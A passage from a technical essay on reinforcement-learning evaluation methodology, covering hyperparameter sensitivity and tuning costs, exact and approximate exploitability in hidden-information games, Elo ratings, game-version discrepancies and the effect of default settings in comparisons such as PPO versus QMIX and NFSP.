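Algorithm B in the invented example wins after heavy tuning because it can change its settings from game to game. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm gains from this. Write $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the average score of configuration $h$ in environment $e$, rescaled so that 0 is the 5th percentile of the results in that environment and 1 is the 95th. With $E$ environments, the algorithm's sensitivity is

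$$\Phi=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h).$$

The first term is the average score when each environment gets its own best configuration. The second is the best average score that a single configuration can reach across all environments. Low exploitability is good, so the signs are reversed for the invented example. Without the rescaling, the sensitivity there is 0.01 for A and 0.18 for B.

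Low sensitivity alone doesn't show that an algorithm is good, because one that does equally badly with every configuration has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the fully tuned score.

Adkins and colleagues used the method on PPO and six variants, each of which rescales some quantity during training. Researchers had hoped this would make PPO easier to tune. For each algorithm, the team tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, for 625 configurations, and trained each configuration 200 times on each of five simulated robots. The seven algorithms required over 4.3 million runs in total.

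No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three variants rescale PPO's estimates of how much better a move was than expected. All three raised both the score and the sensitivity, and in two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. Tuned scores alone would have made these two look like plain improvements.

Adkins and colleagues also start from the best shared configuration and find the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Some variants gained almost nothing after the third hyperparameter, while others kept improving with each one. Whether PPO or one of its variants ranked higher depended on how many hyperparameters the researchers tuned.

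The most useful hyperparameter to tune also differed between algorithms. When only one could be tuned, ordinary PPO gained most from λ, which controls how PPO combines short-term and long-term evidence about a move. The two variants with the large rise in sensitivity gained most from the learning rate of the network that predicts results. Tuning the same single hyperparameter for every algorithm can therefore favour one of them.

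Both measures depend on the choice of environments and on the values in the sweep. Adding easy games, in which every configuration does well, would tend to make an algorithm look less sensitive. Using few seeds would make it look more sensitive, because the first term picks a separate winner in each game, so lucky runs can inflate it more than the second term. This effect is negligible with 200 runs per configuration but could be large with three.

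### Charging an algorithm for its tuning

Sensitivity measures how much tuning improves performance, but it doesn't account for the resources tuning uses. Tang and Zhang, in *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, argue that researchers should add these to the resources used for training.

In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, all configurations can learn from the same data, so the data needed to tune over $C$ configurations grows only with $\log C$. But in reinforcement learning, each configuration has to generate its own data by acting, so the data needed grows with $C$. Trying every combination of three values for each of $m$ hyperparameters means $C=3^m$, so each extra hyperparameter triples the data needed.

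Tang and Zhang support this with a lower bound. Suppose a tuning method has $T$ episodes (complete attempts at the task) to divide among $C$ configurations. They prove that no method can guarantee, with probability above one half, that it will do as well as the best configuration would if run alone for $2T/C$ episodes. With 50 configurations and ten million episodes, $2T/C$ is 400,000.

The proof assumes that the tuning method treats the algorithm as a black box, that configurations cannot share data, and that the method can never safely drop a configuration that starts badly, because it might later overtake the rest. The bound therefore describes the worst case, and someone who can recognize a hopeless run may do much better. The exponential growth also depends on trying every combination of hyperparameter values. With a fixed number of random configurations, as Rudolph and colleagues used,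 extra hyperparameters do not add runs.

Tang and Zhang derive two measures from the bound. Effective sample complexity is the number of configurations multiplied by the number of episodes the best one needs to reach a target. It is 18 million for an algorithm with 9 configurations that needs two million episodes, and 81 million for one that learns twice as fast but has 81 configurations. Effective area under the curve is the reward a configuration collects in its first $T/C$ episodes, multiplied by $C$.

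They then compared three algorithms on five simulated robots. The simplest, GRPO, has no network for predicting results and had 9 configurations. Plain PPO had 27, and PPO with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a more elaborate way of judging moves, had 81. When each algorithm used its best configuration and there was no penalty for tuning, PPO with GAE came first, plain PPO second and GRPO last. With the penalty, plain PPO came first on both measures. GRPO did worst on both despite having the fewest configurations, and in two environments it never reached the target.

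However, the size of the tuning penalty, and therefore the new ranking, depends partly on which hyperparameter values the researchers chose to try. The penalty for PPO with GAE was three times that for plain PPO because Tang and Zhang tried three values of λ. If they had fixed λ at a sensible value, the two penalties would have been equal. Their results suggest that fixing hyperparameters is often wise, since tuning more of them usually made the adjusted scores worse. But they found good values for the fixed hyperparameters using results from the same five environments, and they did not count that search in the penalty.

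### Tuning on short trials

Another way to limit tuning is to shorten each trial. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for systems that must keep learning long after their designers stop adjusting them. If a system will run for $n$ steps, the designers may train each configuration for only $k$% of $n$. They then fix the best configuration and run it for all $n$ steps.

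In two experiments with DQN, the full run lasted ten million steps and the trials lasted 100,000, so $k$ was 1. DQN learned quickly with the settings that won these trials, but its performance later collapsed. In Catch, a game of catching falling objects, the best learning rate was 0.001 in the short trials but 0.0001 in full-length ones. Performance improved as Mesbahi and colleagues lengthened the trials.

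In Catch, two parts of what DQN observed changed places every 10,000 steps, whereas the rules of poker don't change. But the same collapse happened in the pole-balancing experiment, where conditions were fixed. So it would be risky to choose settings for a long poker run from its first 1% and assume that they will still be good at the end.

This affects some algorithms more than others. Mesbahi and colleagues found that several modifications to DQN reduced the damage, including a penalty that keeps the network's weights close to their starting values. Tuning every algorithm on full-length runs could easily hide this advantage.

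### Whether heavy tuning is the fairest test

There is a good argument for tuning heavily anyway. If an algorithm loses because of poor settings, we learn little about the algorithm from the result, and only a thorough search can show how well it can perform. PPO's history in hidden-information games is an example.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, give a further reason to accept heavy tuning in games. They distinguish research that aims to solve a simulated task for its own sake from research that uses the simulation as a stand-in for learning in the real world. Someone solving a simulated task can throw away every failed run and keep the best strategy, but a system that learns while running a water treatment plant can't undo the damage from a bad configuration. Vandergrift and colleagues class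 work on Go and poker as solving simulators, so a large sweep is acceptable in these games by their standard.

One objection to comparing tuned algorithms is that people with large games rarely have the compute for a tuning sweep. In Rudolph's study, tuning one algorithm in one game took roughly 7,350 CPU hours. If each run took a hundred times as long, the same sweep would need about 84 years on a single CPU. Larger games also make exploitability harder to measure, so it is harder to tell which configuration is best. How well an algorithm performs after fifty tuning trials matters little to a user who will stop after five. Vandergrift and colleagues themselves list total computation among the suitable measures for solving a simulator, and tuning can easily account for most of that computation.

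Users can sometimes benefit from other people's heavy tuning, as Rudolph and colleagues did when they borrowed MMD's entropy coefficient. This works only when good settings carry over from one game to another, and the single-agent evidence is discouraging. Adkins and colleagues found considerable sensitivity to settings even among five fairly similar robots.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fair comparison gives every algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well". A comparison can meet that standard whether each algorithm gets five tuning trials or fifty. But the best algorithm after five trials may not be the best after fifty, so a paper should state how many it allowed.

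### What game studies have done

Rudolph and colleagues use none of the methods from single-agent research described above, and apparently no study of hidden-information games does. The nearest case is *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which includes experiments on 9x9 Go, where both players see the whole board. For Go, the researchers ran a sweep, chose one set of values that did uniformly well, and repeated their experiments with it. Elsewhere in the paper, they tuned one algorithm, ReBRAC, separately in each environment and gave others a single set of values for a whole group of environments, following the usual practice for each algorithm. This makes sense for comparing two versions of the same algorithm, but ranking ReBRAC against the others on those results would be misleading because ReBRAC was tuned for each task.

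Rudolph and colleagues may already have most of the data for a comparison with one configuration per algorithm. If each algorithm did use the same fifty configurations in every game, they could find the configuration with the best average across games for each algorithm and train it on ten new seeds in each game. For seven algorithms this would take 350 runs, or about 17,000 CPU hours, 5% of what the original study used. Comparing the algorithms at their default settings would take another 350 runs.

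## Choosing the games and the measure of strength

Researchers need to choose the measure of strength before they start tuning, because a sweep finds the configurations that score best on whatever they measure. If they tune for wins against one opponent and then report exploitability, they are reporting it for configurations they chose for beating that opponent.

Even rock-paper-scissors shows how much this matters. Suppose a sweep produces four strategies. Three of them play a favourite move 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time. The fourth plays all three moves equally often. The table gives each strategy's average winnings per round against three possible test opponents.

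| Strategy | Against mostly rock | Against mostly paper | Against mostly scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock | 0 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Mostly paper | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 | 0.70 |
| Mostly scissors | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tunes against the mostly-rock opponent will pick mostly paper, which loses badly to anyone who favours scissors, and one who tunes against the mostly-paper opponent will pick mostly scissors. Neither will pick the even mixture, because it averages zero against every opponent, although it is the only one of the four strategies that nobody can exploit. Averaging over all three opponents doesn't separate the strategies, since all four then score zero. With a second mostly-rock opponent in the pool, mostly paper again scores highest, averaging 0.12.

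According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), one reason to compute exact best responses is that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that happen to exploit those opponents' mistakes.

### Exact exploitability

Measuring exploitability doesn't require choosing opponents, because the opponent is always a best response to the strategy being tested. But finding a best response requires considering the whole game, and each of the four board games in the 7,000-run study has between 19 and 30 billion states. OpenSpiel's own code runs out of memory on games this large. The software Rudolph and colleagues wrote for their study, exp-a-spiel, can handle them, and other researchers can download it.

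The program works with the *sequence form* of a game. A sequence is the series of moves that one player has made so far, together with what that player saw along the way. Its weight is the product of the probabilities with which the strategy chooses those moves. If a poker player bets half the time with a certain hand, and calls 40% of the time when the opponent then raises, the sequence "bet, then call" has a weight of 0.2. Write $x$ for the list of player 1's weights and $y$ for player 2's. The average payoff to player 1 is

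$$J = x^{\top}Ay,$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the payoff for each pair of sequences that can end a game, multiplied by the probability of the dice or cards involved. The payoff is linear in each player's weights, which makes a best response easy to find when the other player's weights are fixed. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the two strategies into the weights $x$ and $y$.
2. Compute $Ay$, which gives the value of each of player 1's sequences against player 2's strategy, and $-A^{\top}x$, which does the same for player 2.
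3. For each player, start from the last decisions in the game and work backwards, taking the best move at every information state and passing its value up to the decision before.
4. Add the two best-response payoffs, and halve the sum to get exploitability as defined earlier.

In rock-paper-scissors, each sequence is a single move. If $y$ is the half-rock strategy, $Ay$ is (0, 0.25, −0.25), which matches the hand calculation.

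The sequence form is roughly a thousand times smaller than the full game tree, but $A$ is still too big to store, so the program generates pieces of it as needed. In the board games, it splits the work into 81 parts, one for each way to play the first two moves, and handles them in parallel. Liar's Dice allows a different shortcut because all bids are public and the players roll only once, at the start.

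Rudolph and colleagues timed both programs on a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory:

| Game | OpenSpiel | exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one die with six faces each | 5 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Liar's Dice, two dice with four faces each | 527 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Liar's Dice, two dice with five faces each | out of memory | 11 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, either version | out of memory | 27 seconds |
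| 3x3 Dark Hex, either version | out of memory | 47 seconds |

At these speeds, one such machine could measure the final strategies from all 5,250 tuning runs in about 46 hours. This adds very little to a study of 345,000 CPU hours, so researchers can use exact exploitability both to choose configurations and to report the final results.

Most earlier papers computed exploitability only in very small games, usually Leduc poker. Leduc has 936 information states, so an algorithm trained for ten million steps visits each one more than 10,000 times on average. 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 million, so the average is well under one visit, and many states never come up in training. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these are different challenges. Leduc requires getting the probabilities almost exactly right in a few familiar situations, while a large game requires playing sensibly in situations the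 algorithm has never met, and an algorithm could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

Even the larger games are small enough to solve without neural networks. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a tabular version of CFR reached an exploitability of about 0.0004 after 512 iterations, while MMD's network was still at about 0.14 after ten million steps. These games are useful as stand-ins for games too big for tables, but it is still unclear how well the algorithm rankings carry over.

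Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In 3x3 Dark Hex, a deterministic first player that loses only to one obscure series of replies has an exploitability of 1, the same as a first player that always loses.

### Approximate exploitability

In larger games, researchers can estimate a strategy's exploitability by freezing it, training an opponent to beat it, and measuring how much the opponent wins. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained such opponents with a combination of search and reinforcement learning. Their estimates converged to the exact figure in small games. In large games, the opponents learned to exploit both weak and strong programs, including a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

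Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can be too low but not too high, because no opponent can win more than a best response does. The half-rock player has an exploitability of 0.25, which an opponent wins by always playing paper. An opponent that has only learned to play paper half the time and rock the other half wins 0.125, so the estimate is half the true exploitability.

In a more serious example, *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) tested its program at poker against a local best-response player, a standard exploiter that could only fold or call in this test. The exploiter found no weakness and lost 434 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand. But a best response can't lose on average when the players take turns in each seat, so this exploiter was far from one. The test is still worth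 running, because the same kind of exploiter had found real weaknesses in earlier poker programs, but a program that passes may still be easy to exploit in other ways.

*NashDreamer* (September 2026) documents a test of this kind unusually well. Its method learns a model of the game, then trains MMD or R-NaD on simulated games as well as real ones. The paper's two largest test games, 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 5-by-5 board, are too big for exploitability to be computed exactly. In this version of Goofspiel, players bid their cards for prizes and see who won each prize but not which card the other player bid.

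For each frozen strategy and each seat, the researchers trained ten PPO opponents with different seeds. Each opponent had 3,000 updates, with 64 games per update, and then played 100,000 games to measure its winnings. The researchers took the strongest of the ten in each seat and added the two results without halving them. They also reported the average over the ten opponents. These are the figures at the end of training, averaged over ten training runs of each method (lower is better):

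| Method | Goofspiel, strongest opponent | Goofspiel, average opponent | Battleship, strongest opponent | Battleship, average opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD with a learned model | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with replayed games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| R-NaD with a learned model | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

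The researchers made these measurements at three points in training. In Goofspiel the ranking was the same by either method at all three points. In Battleship one neighbouring pair changed places each time:

- after 10,000 updates, R-NaD and R-NaD with replayed games;
- after 20,000 updates, MMD and R-NaD with a learned model;
- after 30,000 updates, R-NaD and R-NaD with a learned model.

All three pairs were very close, and the same method was least exploitable by either measure, so the choice between strongest and average made little difference to the main conclusions.

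The researchers also checked for opponents that had trained too little. A best response must earn at least as much as the strategy it replaces, so they flagged any result where a trained opponent earned less. They flagged nothing when they used the strongest opponent. When they used the average, they flagged only the 0.093 for R-NaD with a learned model in Goofspiel, because the opponents earned too little in two of the ten training runs. That figure is the lowest in the table, so it made the strategy look the safest.

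This check is easy to pass, since an opponent that gains 0.1 passes even if a best response would gain 0.5. The strongest opponent won about 0.2 more than the average one in Battleship, but less than 0.08 more in Goofspiel. Because the ten Battleship opponents differed this much despite having the same training, an eleventh might well do better still, so the Battleship figures are probably further below the true values than the Goofspiel figures are.

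*NashDreamer* treats figures as comparable when the opponents had the same budget. This is a reasonable rule, but equal budgets don't guarantee equal errors, because some strategies may be harder to learn to exploit than others. For example, a strategy that stays very random gives its opponent noisier feedback, so the opponent may need more games to find the same weakness. Researchers can test for this by doubling the opponents' budget and checking whether the ranking changes. They can also run the same opponents in a smaller game where they know the exact answer, as Timbers and colleagues did.

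Picking the strongest of ten opponents can also raise the estimate, since that opponent may have been lucky in its test games. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 100,000 games per opponent, this adds at most about 0.005 per seat on average. With 100 games per opponent, it could add 0.15, and the estimate might then exceed the true exploitability.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Training ten opponents in each of two seats, for 3,000 updates each, takes 60,000 updates per measurement, twice as many as it took to train the strategy. Few researchers could do this for every configuration in a sweep. A test that needs less computation could choose the finalists, but then the sweep would favour strategies that resist weak opponents.

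### Matches between programs

When exploitability is impractical to compute, most researchers have the programs play each other. They often use the results to rank the programs by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Each program gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often the higher-rated program will win.

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Elo can reproduce a set of win rates only if they have no cyclic part, meaning that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example that violates this condition even though the players don't form a cycle. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. From the first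 two figures, Elo would predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. Elo ratings can therefore only approximate these three win rates, and adding near-copies of one player can change the ratings. The same paper cites evidence that real cycles occur among Go programs and in human chess.

*NashDreamer* shows that head-to-head results can disagree with exploitability even when there are no cycles. In Battleship, R-NaD with a learned model beat all four other methods at the end of training, winning between 57% and 68% of its games, yet it was the second most exploitable of the five. MMD lost to all the others but was the second least exploitable. These results contained no cycle, since each method beat every method ranked below it, although one pair was almost exactly level. In Goofspiel, R-NaD with and without the learned model were level in direct play at 49.7% to 50.3%, but the estimated exploitability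 was 0.168 with the model and 0.356 without it.

*NashDreamer* considers exploitability the more reliable measure. I agree for Goofspiel, where the gap is large and the opponents seem to have trained well enough. The Battleship estimates are rougher, so part of the contradiction there may come from weak opponents. But the two measures gave similar results in the five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied.

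Matches against a shared opponent are not much easier to interpret. Schmid and colleagues beat Slumbot, a strong public poker program, by 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Fan and Farina (2026) beat it by 33 ± 19 with a variant of PPO in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The second margin is larger but much less certain, and the two teams name different versions of Slumbot. Even with precise figures against the same version, the comparison would only show which program wins more against Slumbot.

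If a program will face a known set of opponents that do not adapt, matches against those opponents are the right measure. The programs should still take each seat equally often, because moving first can be an advantage. With perfect play on both sides, the first player in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe wins an average of 0.67 per game. In card games, duplicate deals also reduce the effect of luck, because the players swap seats and replay the same cards.

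### How the choice of games affects the result

Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers and the games in which each measured strength. Nearly all the exact exploitability figures come from five small games:

| Game | Information states | Papers with exact exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 2x2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 94 | 1 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 18 |
| Liar's Dice, one die with four faces each | 1,024 | 1 |
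| 2x2 Battleship | 3,286 | 2 |
| Liar's Dice, one die with six faces each | 24,576 | 5 |

Another paper used Kuhn poker, which is even simpler than Leduc. The smallest game in the 7,000-run study has over 200 times as many information states as the largest game in this table. For bigger games such as Stratego and dark chess, the earlier papers used matches or estimates. Schmid and colleagues measured exact exploitability in Leduc and on a small map of the board game Scotland Yard, but they too used matches for full-size poker and Scotland Yard.

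Because so many papers use Leduc, researchers may have kept ideas that worked there and dropped ideas that would have worked better in large games. Results in *NashDreamer* show how misleading Leduc could be. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which has no dice or cards, R-NaD with a learned model matched plain R-NaD's final exploitability after about a quarter as much real play. In Leduc, with the same settings, the learned-model version did worse than plain R-NaD because the model could not reliably tell which private cards the players held. It recovered only after the researchers changed two settings for Leduc. Researchers testing only on Leduc might therefore have rejected the method, and they would have missed its main weakness if they had tested only on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

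Whether MMD or R-NaD did better also depended on the game. In Goofspiel, R-NaD's estimated exploitability was about half of MMD's, but in Battleship MMD did better. The researchers used one general configuration of MMD, taken from Rudolph and colleagues, in every game, so neither result shows how the algorithms compare when well tuned. Still, testing on either game alone would have given a clear but misleading ranking. When a comparison covers only a few games, replacing one of them can change the overall ranking.

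The games should differ in ways likely to affect the comparison, such as whether chance plays a part, whether cards or moves are hidden, how long a game lasts and how much the first player is favoured. At least one game should allow exploitability to be computed exactly, and at least one should be close in size to the games that the conclusion is about.

### Different games with the same name

A game's name is not always enough to identify it. Rudolph and colleagues report 15.73 million information states and 235.93 million total states for Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Fan and Farina report 52.4 million and 1.31 billion for what appears to be the same game, even though Farina worked on both papers and both describe the same bidding rule.

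Neither paper explains its count, but the arithmetic suggests an answer. There are 20 possible bids, from "one dice showing one" to "four dice showing five", and each bid must rank above the last. A history of bids is therefore any subset of the 20, which gives $2^{20}$ histories. A player can roll two dice in 25 ways if their order matters and in 15 if it doesn't. The published figures then fit almost exactly:

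| | Information states | All states |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | $15\times2^{20}$ = 15.73 million | $15^2\times2^{20}$ = 235.93 million |
| Fan and Farina | $25\times2^{21}$ = 52.43 million | $25^2\times2^{21}$ = 1.31 billion |

So Fan and Farina seem to count a roll of 1 and 2 separately from a roll of 2 and 1. Also counting finished games would explain the remaining factor of two, since a call of "liar" can follow any history with at least one bid. Rudolph and colleagues' figures for the one-die games, which explicitly include finished games, follow the same pattern. The two papers probably study the same game but count it differently.

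Other versions of a game differ in their rules. The abrupt version of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has about 23 million information states, and the ordinary version has about 6 million. *NashDreamer* uses two versions of Goofspiel, one with the prizes in a fixed order and one with them in a random order.

The scale of the payoffs can differ too. *NashDreamer* divides the rewards in Leduc by 13, the largest possible bet, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Exploitability on that scale is one-thirteenth of its value in chips. *StratFormer* (2026) halves the sum of the two players' gains in Leduc, but *NashDreamer* doesn't.

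### What to write down before the first run

Researchers who see the results first can easily find a reason to prefer the measure or the game that favours their own algorithm. A dated plan makes this harder, or at least makes it visible. It should cover:

- **The games.** Give the software version, the exact rules, the payoff scale and the number of information states, and say what that number counts. Commit to reporting every game on the list.
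- **The main measure.** Give the formula, including whether it halves the sum, and use the same measure to choose configurations and to report results. If exploitability is too expensive for the sweep, name the cheaper substitute.
- **The moment of measurement.** Say whether the score comes from the end of training or from the best point along the way, and whether it belongs to the current strategy or to an average of earlier ones.
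- **Trained opponents.** Fix their algorithm, settings, number of updates, number of seeds and number of test games. Say whether the strongest or the average opponent counts, and what happens if the opponents turn out to be too weak. One sensible rule is to double the budget for every method, not only for the one with the suspicious result.
- **Matches.** Name the opponents and their versions, the number of games and the split between seats. If the algorithms under comparison make up the pool, say how many copies of each take part.
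- **Disagreements.** Decide which measure settles the ranking if exploitability and matches point in different directions, and report both.

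## Choosing default settings and the range to search

Most sweeps search a range around each algorithm's defaults, so the defaults can affect the result even when researchers tune every algorithm. An algorithm whose defaults lie near good settings will have many good configurations in its sweep, while one whose defaults lie far from them may have none.

### The entropy coefficient

The clearest case in the 7,000-run study is the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards a strategy for staying random. Rudolph and colleagues list the values that seven popular libraries use for PPO:

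| Library | Default entropy coefficient |
|---|---|
| RLlib | 0 |
| Stable Baselines | 0 |
| RL-Games | 0 or 0.01 |
| Tianshou | 0 or 0.01 |
| CleanRL | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| OpenSpiel | 0.01 |
| PufferLib | 0.01 |

In their own runs of PPO, PPG and MMD, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results. These values are 5 to 20 times the highest default in the table.

The library defaults are reasonable for single-agent tasks, where a learner has less reason to stay unpredictable. When Sokota and colleagues tried MMD on such tasks, they set the equivalent hyperparameter to 0.01 for Atari games and 0.0001 for simulated robots.

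For their sweep, Rudolph and colleagues replaced OpenSpiel's 0.01 with 0.05. The sweep multiplies each default by a factor between 1/8 and 8, so the starting value determines which seven coefficients it can try:

| Starting value | Coefficients in the sweep | Number from 0.05 to 0.2 | Expected configurations out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 3 | about 21 |
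| 0.01 | 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 | 1 | about 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what would have happened with the default entropy coefficient from RLlib or Stable Baselines, which is zero. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so all fifty configurations would have trained without an entropy bonus. PPO would probably have looked as weak as it did in the original MMD experiments, and a larger sweep of the same kind would not have helped.

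The difference between 21 and 7 also matters because the study kept five finalists per algorithm and game. Suppose one in five configurations with a good entropy coefficient is excellent, and no others are. A sweep starting from 0.05 would then contain about four excellent configurations, nearly enough to fill the five places. A sweep starting from 0.01 would typically contain one or two, with about a 20% chance of containing none.

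This example probably exaggerates the effect. The range from 0.05 to 0.2 comes from averages over many configurations, and some configurations outside it may do well if their other settings compensate.

### Where the 0.05 came from

Sokota and colleagues did not use a constant 0.05. They lowered MMD's temperature during training according to

$$\alpha_t = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{t}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far. The temperature was 0.5 after 100,000 steps, 0.16 after a million and 0.05 only at the end of the run. Its average over the whole run was 0.1, and it stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 for the last 94% of training. That is the same range that later gave the best averages with constant coefficients.

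Borrowing this published value as a starting point is sensible because MMD's temperature and PPO's entropy coefficient have nearly the same effect. Rudolph and colleagues also disclose the change and point out that 0.01 is still in their search range.

However, Sokota and colleagues had already tuned it for two of the five test games, and the later study's tuning budget does not include that work. NFSP had no comparable advantage, since its starting values came from OpenSpiel's example for Leduc poker.

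Sokota and colleagues had already used the same Leduc example for NFSP in their 2022 comparison. They warned that their results might be unfair to NFSP because RLlib's defaults for PPO were probably stronger than OpenSpiel's for NFSP. The 7,000-run study still used the Leduc values as the centre of NFSP's sweep.

This head start weakens the evidence that PPO is better than NFSP, especially in the games where the two were close. It doesn't undermine the finding that PPO can play these games well.

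Researchers could estimate the size of the head start from the existing runs. About 21 of PPO's fifty configurations should have a coefficient of 0.025 or less, below the good range. If the best of these still beat NFSP's best, the borrowed value was not decisive. A fuller test would give NFSP the same kind of help, for example by starting its sweep from the settings Heinrich and Silver chose for Limit Texas Hold'em.

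Tracing a default to its source can also reveal copying errors. MMD has a second borrowed value, 0.05. In the original paper, this is the final value of the step size $\eta$, and the penalty on large updates is multiplied by $1/\eta$, which is 20. Rudolph and colleagues list 0.05 as the multiplier itself. Read literally, their multiplier is 400 times smaller than the original, a difference far too large for the sweep to correct. The difference may be only notational, since their MMD closely matched the original results, but a reader cannot tell from the two papers.

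### A random sweep rarely tests the defaults

The sweep almost never runs the exact defaults, as shown earlier for PPO, and it rarely comes close to them. Each hyperparameter has a one-in-seven chance of keeping its default value. With 13 hyperparameters, an average NFSP configuration keeps about two defaults and changes the other eleven, seven of them by a factor of four or more. The chance that at least one of the fifty configurations keeps seven or more defaults is about 5%. These figures are calculated from the sampling rule; Rudolph and colleagues do not report them.

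Changing so many defaults does little harm if they are poor. But good settings often depend on each other, as the learning rate does on the batch size, and a random sweep breaks up combinations that someone has already tuned. This may have hurt ESCHER's results. The sweep varied nine of its defaults, most of which were its designers' own settings. The odds are about 800,000 to one against any of the fifty configurations keeping all nine. So the study shows that ESCHER did badly near its designers' settings, but it almost certainly did not test those exact settings.

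Adding the unchanged defaults as a fifty-first configuration for every algorithm would have fixed this with only 105 more runs, which is 2% more than the tuning round used.

### PPO and QMIX in cooperative games

A similar dispute arose earlier over games in which the players form a team. Many researchers thought PPO needed too much training data for these games and preferred algorithms such as QMIX. QMIX learns a value for each player's moves and combines these into a team value that can never fall when one player's value rises.

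In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found that PPO matched or beat its rivals in most of their tests. Many of these tests were short battles from the video game StarCraft II, with a separate learner controlling each unit on one side. Alexandre Bayen and Eugene Vinitsky, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the 7,000-run study.

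Part of PPO's bad reputation came from using settings that suit single-agent tasks. Researchers who train simulated robots commonly split each batch of data into 32 or 64 pieces and go over it tens of times. In StarCraft, Yu and colleagues found that PPO did best on 22 of 23 maps when they didn't split the batch. With four pieces, it failed on every map they selected for this test. Going over the data five or ten times worked well, but 15 times gave poor results. Four pieces is OpenSpiel's default for PPO, so Rudolph and colleagues later centred their sweep on it, although the sweep could also try one or two.

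To be fair to QMIX, Yu and colleagues tuned it with a grid of the same size as PPO's. PPO still won by a wide margin on some of the hardest maps. But Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got far better results from QMIX by tuning it separately on each map. Their paper is not a reply to Yu and colleagues, since they posted it a month earlier. The table gives win rates from both papers on four of the hardest maps:

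| Map | PPO (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX before retuning (Hu and colleagues) | QMIX after retuning (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 88% | 9% | 0% | 93% |
| corridor | 100% | 84% | 0% | 100% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84% | 83% | 3% | 93% |

On the 6h_vs_8z map, QMIX won 0%, 9% or 93% of its games depending on who had tuned it and how. The 93% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result of a search on that one map. When Hu and colleagues chose a general configuration using two other maps, QMIX still won 84% of its games on 6h_vs_8z.

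Some of the gains came from single changes. QMIX starts by making many random moves and gradually makes fewer. On 6h_vs_8z, extending this period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 percentage points, but training collapsed when the period was a million steps. On corridor, replacing the optimiser RMSProp with Adam changed the results from almost all losses to almost all wins. The tuned hyperparameters that Yu and colleagues name as examples include neither of these settings. Giving two algorithms grids of the same size therefore doesn't ensure that both grids include the settings that matter.

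Hu and colleagues also retested several newer algorithms whose inventors had reported beating QMIX. After similar tuning, QMIX averaged 94.9% on the harder maps, and the four value-based alternatives averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%. These gaps are small given only five runs per result, but the large improvements previously reported over QMIX had disappeared.

Yu and colleagues' main conclusion, that PPO is a strong choice for cooperative games, still holds, but PPO no longer has a large lead over QMIX on the hardest maps. NFSP could be in the position QMIX was in, because it was also given a search of equal size around starting settings that may have been poor. Nobody seems to have retuned NFSP on the five hidden-information games as thoroughly as Hu and colleagues retuned QMIX.

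### Taking better defaults from earlier sweeps

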